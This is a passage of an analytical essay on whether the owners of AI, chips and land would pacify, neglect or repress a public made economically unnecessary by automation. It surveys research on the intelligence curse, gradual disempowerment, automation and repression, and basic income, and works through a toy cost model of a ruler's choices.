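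If people were given a share of computing power, many would want to sell it. In 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs cheaply, while others gave them to investment funds that collapsed, and a few businessmen ended up owning much of Russian industry. To avoid this, the law could let people rent out their computing power for a year at a time but never sell it. It would also have to give them a percentage of all capacity rather than a fixed amount, which would lose its value as companies built more and faster machines.

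Besides bargaining with these shares, the residents of a town could pool them to run a freely available AI model for their own clinic, school and businesses. They would still need land, energy and materials from elsewhere, but they would have an alternative if an AI company raised its prices or cut them off.

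## Whether the owners of AI would want to pacify the public

Land, energy and materials may stay expensive however cheap intelligence becomes. Their owners could have a lot of power over everyone else, even if robots did all the work. But they would need a reason to use that power to keep people quiet, and according to the two best-known arguments about this, they would mostly lose interest in the public.

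### Why cheap goods can stay scarce

Suppose a new house costs $400,000, of which $250,000 pays for the building and $150,000 for the land. If robots cut the cost of building by 90%, the house would still cost $175,000, and probably more, because buyers who save on construction can bid more for the same plots.

Taller buildings would spread the cost of the land over more homes, but in most cities a builder needs a permit. Robots that could build forty floors in a month wouldn't help where the city allows only four. Permits cost very little to issue, so the city could end a shortage caused by height limits at any time. Support for these limits usually comes from homeowners protecting their views and property values, rather than from rulers who want obedient tenants.

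Water can be scarce for legal reasons too. In much of the western United States, whoever first used a river has priority over later users. In a drought, a farm that began irrigating in the 1880s can take its full share before a newer city gets any. Robots could dig the city a canal, but that wouldn't add water to the river. Cheap energy would help more, because a city on the coast could then afford to take the salt out of seawater.

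Patents keep medicines such as the appetite drugs expensive, but a patent normally lasts 20 years, after which other manufacturers can make the drug.

AI could even make necessities more expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible economy in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. People would struggle to afford the basics while total output soared. Entertainment that depends mainly on computation, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters, could still be cheap.

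*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains why the owners of physical things would gain so much. In the paper's model, production needs both machines and instructions for the machines, and neither is much use without the other. Once AI can supply nearly unlimited instructions, hardware such as chips and robots becomes the scarce part, and the share of all income going to its owners rises toward 100 percent.

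Americans already own this kind of wealth very unequally. The Gini scale runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

### Who could withhold them

When many suppliers sell a good cheaply, none of them gets much power from it. If a town has five automated bakeries and one refuses to serve the mayor's critics, the critics can go to another. To deny them bread, the mayor would have to control something every bakery needs, such as electricity or a license, or something every customer needs, such as a way to pay.

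Researchers disagree about whether AI models will be a bottleneck. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. An AI company spends heavily to train a model and then very little on each answer, much as a railroad spends heavily on track and little on each extra passenger.

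Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that only the most advanced model is very expensive to train. About six months later, other developers can train an equally good one for a fraction of the price, and many of them release theirs for free. Goldstein and Salib also think that having the most users is no longer a decisive advantage, because new models improve mainly through training on problems that engineers set up, and less through training on text that people have written.

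Goldstein and Salib have the better argument about necessities, because a bakery or a clinic can run well on a model that is six months behind. But a six-month lead could matter a lot in a war. Free models will also keep coming only if developers keep releasing them and governments allow it.

Their essay deliberately leaves out chips, cloud computing and electricity, where bottlenecks may be much tighter. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a cloud company with its own AI models could favor them over its competitors' models.

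*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) says that most of these chips are in a few rich countries and that other countries have to rent them. Governments already use control over chips against one another, as the United States has done since 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Irwin and colleagues want to use that control to help the public, through a tax on AI use that cloud companies would help governments enforce.

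The maker of a machine may also be able to switch it off. In 2022 Russian soldiers stole farm equipment from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine and found that someone had locked it remotely. A government that could do this to every farm robot in the country would control the food supply, but only crudely, as Egypt's rulers controlled bread, because shutting down farms would make food scarce for its supporters as well as its critics.

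Income is the bottleneck most likely to affect people one at a time. Competition between bakeries doesn't help a woman who has no money. If a machine has taken her job and she lives on a monthly payment from the state, an official who can stop the payment can stop her buying bread, renting an apartment or seeing a doctor. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about whole countries. A government that lives on taxes from AI and hands out some of the money no longer needs its people, even though they depend on it. An AI wealth fund would carry this risk too, unless the law gave everyone an equal payment that no official could stop.

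### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments and companies look after people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and a technology company gives its engineers free meals because they could leave for a competitor. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, schools and free meals stop paying for themselves.

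Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people poorly. They expect the effect of AI to be worse. Oil states still need some people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace those people too, and it won't run out.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The more a government depends on AI companies for revenue, as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, the less reason it has to invest in its people.

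Drago and Laine dispute the common reply that some jobs are safe because people will always want humans to do them. They argue that parents' desire for human teachers, for example, won't matter if the parents have no money and the state has no reason to pay for a school.

The evidence from resource-rich countries is weaker than they suggest. Their main example of misery is the Democratic Republic of Congo, but most of its mineral wealth is still in the ground, and the country has suffered decades of war. Irwin and colleagues repeat the argument and write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Eibl and Hertog found that rulers of oil-rich countries who feared a revolution spent more on schools. Norway has shared its oil wealth widely without a revolution.

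Drago and Laine discuss both of these exceptions. On Norway, they cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that the most democratic ones did not. Drago and Laine also think AI will remove rulers' fear of revolution, because surveillance would find rebels early and armed drones would defeat them.

If Drago and Laine are right, AI's owners would have nothing to fear from the public, so the generosity of threatened oil rulers tells us little about how they would behave. Drago and Laine cite a historical precedent from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. An army of drones would return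 power to the few people who controlled it.

### Losing power without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is especially selfish. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the courts and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could replace people in each of these roles, and each replacement might look sensible at the time because it saved money or helped a country keep up with a rival.

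In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or a basic income. They still vote, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and draft laws, and growing prosperity hides how little influence people have left. In the worse version, people can't afford necessities.

The milder version resembles bread and circuses, but nobody has to be trying to keep the public quiet. People are comfortable because the economy is rich, and they lose power because nobody needs them. They could lose power even if they protested constantly, so taking away their comforts wouldn't restore it.

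Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI could pacify people. They expect AI companions to offer unlimited patience and affection, and worry about entertainment far more compelling than today's social media. If they are right, people could become passive while they still have the power to object.

Accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions this assumption. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, so mass unemployment could ruin many of the companies that buy AI services. AI progress might then stall while people still had some power.

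### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler would lose 1,000 if a revolt succeeded, and that there is a 10 percent chance of that. If the ruler does nothing, the expected loss is 10 percent of 1,000, or 100. Providing for people costs 80 and cuts the risk to 4 percent, for a total expected loss of 80 + 40 = 120. Repression costs 90 and cuts the risk to 3 percent, for a total of 90 + 30 = 120, so the ruler loses least by doing nothing.

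| | Neglect | Provision | Repression | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision costs 80, repression 90 | 100 | 120 | 120 | Neglect |
| Provision costs 5, repression 90 | 100 | 45 | 120 | Provision |
| Both cost 5 | 100 | 45 | 35 | Repression |
| Both cost 5, and the risk starts at 0.5% | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | Neglect |

In the second row, robots have made food and housing very cheap, and the ruler provides them. People who worry about bread and circuses have this future in mind. But the same technology could make cameras, informers and soldiers cheap, in which case the ruler would choose repression instead.

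In the last row, the public is almost harmless, perhaps because it can no longer strike and the army consists of machines. Provision and repression reduce the risk by the same proportions as before, but so little risk remains that neither is worth spending even 5 on. Provision would have to cost less than 3 to beat neglect. A ruler's choice therefore depends on the cost of repression and how dangerous the public is, as well as on how cheap the goods are.

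A ruler can also combine provision and repression, as Bismarck and Sultan Qaboos did. If provision cuts the 10 percent risk to 4 percent, and repression then cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion as before, the risk falls to 1.2 percent. When each costs 5, the total is 22, which is less than for either alone.

The answer would also change if the ruler had more to lose. If AI made the ruler ten times richer, a 0.5 percent risk would mean an expected loss of 50 from neglect, 25 from provision and 20 from repression. A very rich ruler might therefore keep spending money to control a public that posed almost no threat.

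Rulers don't have to treat everyone alike, either. A modern ruler might look after the people who live near the palace, as Rome's emperors did, and the engineers who maintain the AI, but neglect everyone else.

Timing also matters, because the public may be dangerous early on and harmless later. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes a model in which an elite gives the public just enough to prevent a revolt and has no reason to keep its promises once the danger has passed. People who expect this should use their leverage to demand things that are harder to take back, such as the vote or constitutional rights. The paper cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that between 1820 and 1938 European countries extended the vote when the threat of revolution was greater. But even the vote would no longer be hard to take back once governments had nothing to fear from the people who would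 lose it.

### Why automation might lead to repression

Some powerful people in business and technology talk about how to calm the public. A hundred millionaires signed an open letter to the 2025 Davos summit that asked governments to tax them and presented the choice as "taxes or pitchforks". Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska ask in a 2025 book, "What should the public demand for abandoning the threat of revolt?" *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) quotes both the letter and the book, and reports that Karp and Zamiska's answer includes civic rituals, a shared sense of purpose and police use of software.

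Acemoglu and colleagues built a model of what a government that represents the owners of capital would do. Workers decide whether to join a revolt, which succeeds only if enough of them take part, and none of them knows exactly how strong the government is. The government can limit automation, repress the workers, or tax incomes and spend the money on a public service. The service keeps workers quiet because they depend on it and could lose it by revolting.

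In the model, more automation leads to more repression. Successful rebels would seize the owners' capital, so they would gain more as machines account for a larger share of income. The government therefore has to keep improving the service to make a revolt unattractive, while the cost of repression stays at the same share of the economy's output. In the long run the government chooses repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup.

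This weakens the hope that cheap necessities will make rulers generous. Workers in the model compare what they have with what they could take. A free apartment might look generous today but do little to calm people who could seize a fortune. In the worked example, providing necessities might then no longer cut the risk to 4 percent, however little it cost.

But the result follows from assumptions about costs that nobody has measured for an AI economy. Governments have also responded differently to past conflicts over jobs and land. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico repressed miners who feared machines would replace them, while American officials found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. In the 1990s, Brazil responded to land protests with some repression and some redistribution.

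### Would owners pay people to stay customers?

Companies might support a basic income because they need customers who can afford their products. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) tests this idea with a model in which AI replaces all skilled workers and a few "oligarchs" control policy. Each oligarch makes one product. Everyone buys the products in the same order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out.

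In a simple example with invented numbers, every worker earns 10, and every product sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Workers can afford the first ten products, so the maker of the twelfth has no customers. He would like a tax of one-third on all profits, which would give each worker another 2 to spend, enough to buy his product.

The maker of the first product, bread, already sells to everyone, so the tax would bring him no new customers and would cut his profit from 0.50 per worker to 0.33. The oligarchs' combined profits would fall from 5 per worker to 4, because workers would spend the extra 2 on goods that cost 1 to make.

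In Saint-Paul's analysis, people get a basic income if a single maker of luxuries sets the policy. If all the oligarchs compete to lobby the government, the policy with the highest total profit wins, and redistribution falls to zero. Under a third policy, oligarchs block AI to preserve the jobs of middle-class customers. A maker of luxuries prefers this if the government can't collect enough tax to pay for a large basic income.

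In *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy*, the slides for a 2024 talk, Saint-Paul sums up the question as Henry Ford versus bread and circuses. In the popular story, Ford raised his workers' wages so that they could buy his cars. A basic income in Saint-Paul's model is closer to Ford's wages than to bread and circuses, because the oligarchs want customers and don't care whether they are quiet.

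Workers in the model also still earn wages for unskilled work. If machines did everything, all the money people spent would have to come from the oligarchs. A company gains nothing by giving people money to buy its own goods, so this motive would disappear when people needed the payments most.

Private owners who wanted to prevent a revolt would have a similar problem, because a quiet public would benefit all of them and each would prefer the others to pay for it. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, companies acting separately automate more than is good for them as a group, because each ignores the extra unrest its automation causes. Pacifying the public therefore probably takes a government, or a single owner powerful enough to act like a government.

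### Competition, voters and goodwill

Competition among AI companies could weaken the intelligence curse, because companies that undercut one another can't make the profits that oil states make. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have enormous revenues but very thin profit margins, and reduce wealth inequality. Most of the benefit would then go to people who use AI. But people without wages would still need money for even cheap goods, and some of the profit would go to whoever owned the land, the power plants and the chips.

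People may also keep the vote. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a legal form for companies run by AI systems and owned by people. They answer the worry about disempowerment by saying that people could still elect representatives to tax and regulate these companies and share out the money. Retired Americans already defend their pensions by voting.

Arbel and colleagues assume that voting will keep working, which Drago and Laine doubt. A politician who wants to ignore an election still needs soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and they have a reason to refuse because their own families voted. Machines have no families to give them that reason. If voters want to keep their power, who commands automated police and soldiers may matter more than the size of a basic income.

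The most hopeful objection is that if helping people costs almost nothing, a ruler needs only a little goodwill to do it. In the last row of the worked example, providing for people costs the ruler 2 more than neglecting them. A ruler willing to give up slightly more than 2 out of 1,000 to see people fed and housed would provide for them even with no fear of revolt.

AI profits could be large enough to fund a basic income quite soon. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates that AI would have to be only five or six times as productive as existing automation to fund one worth 11 percent of economic output. In the United States that is roughly $10,000 a year per person. If output then grew tenfold, the same payment would take only 1.1 percent of it, though $10,000 might not cover the rent if land prices had risen too.

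Drago and Laine accept that abundance could leave people alive and comfortable even after they lost power. But they don't think greed has a natural limit, and they expect countries to keep competing however rich everyone becomes. They also argue that a country that taxed AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals. That danger is real if the payment takes 11 percent of the economy, but much smaller if it takes 1 percent.

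Foreign aid is a fair test of what goodwill achieves by itself, because people in poor countries can't vote in rich ones or threaten their governments. The record is discouraging. In 1970 the United Nations asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income to poorer ones, and most have never reached that level. Aid has paid for vaccines and food that saved many millions of lives, but it has also been easy to cut because the people who relied on it couldn't prevent it, as happened when the United States cut its aid in 2025.
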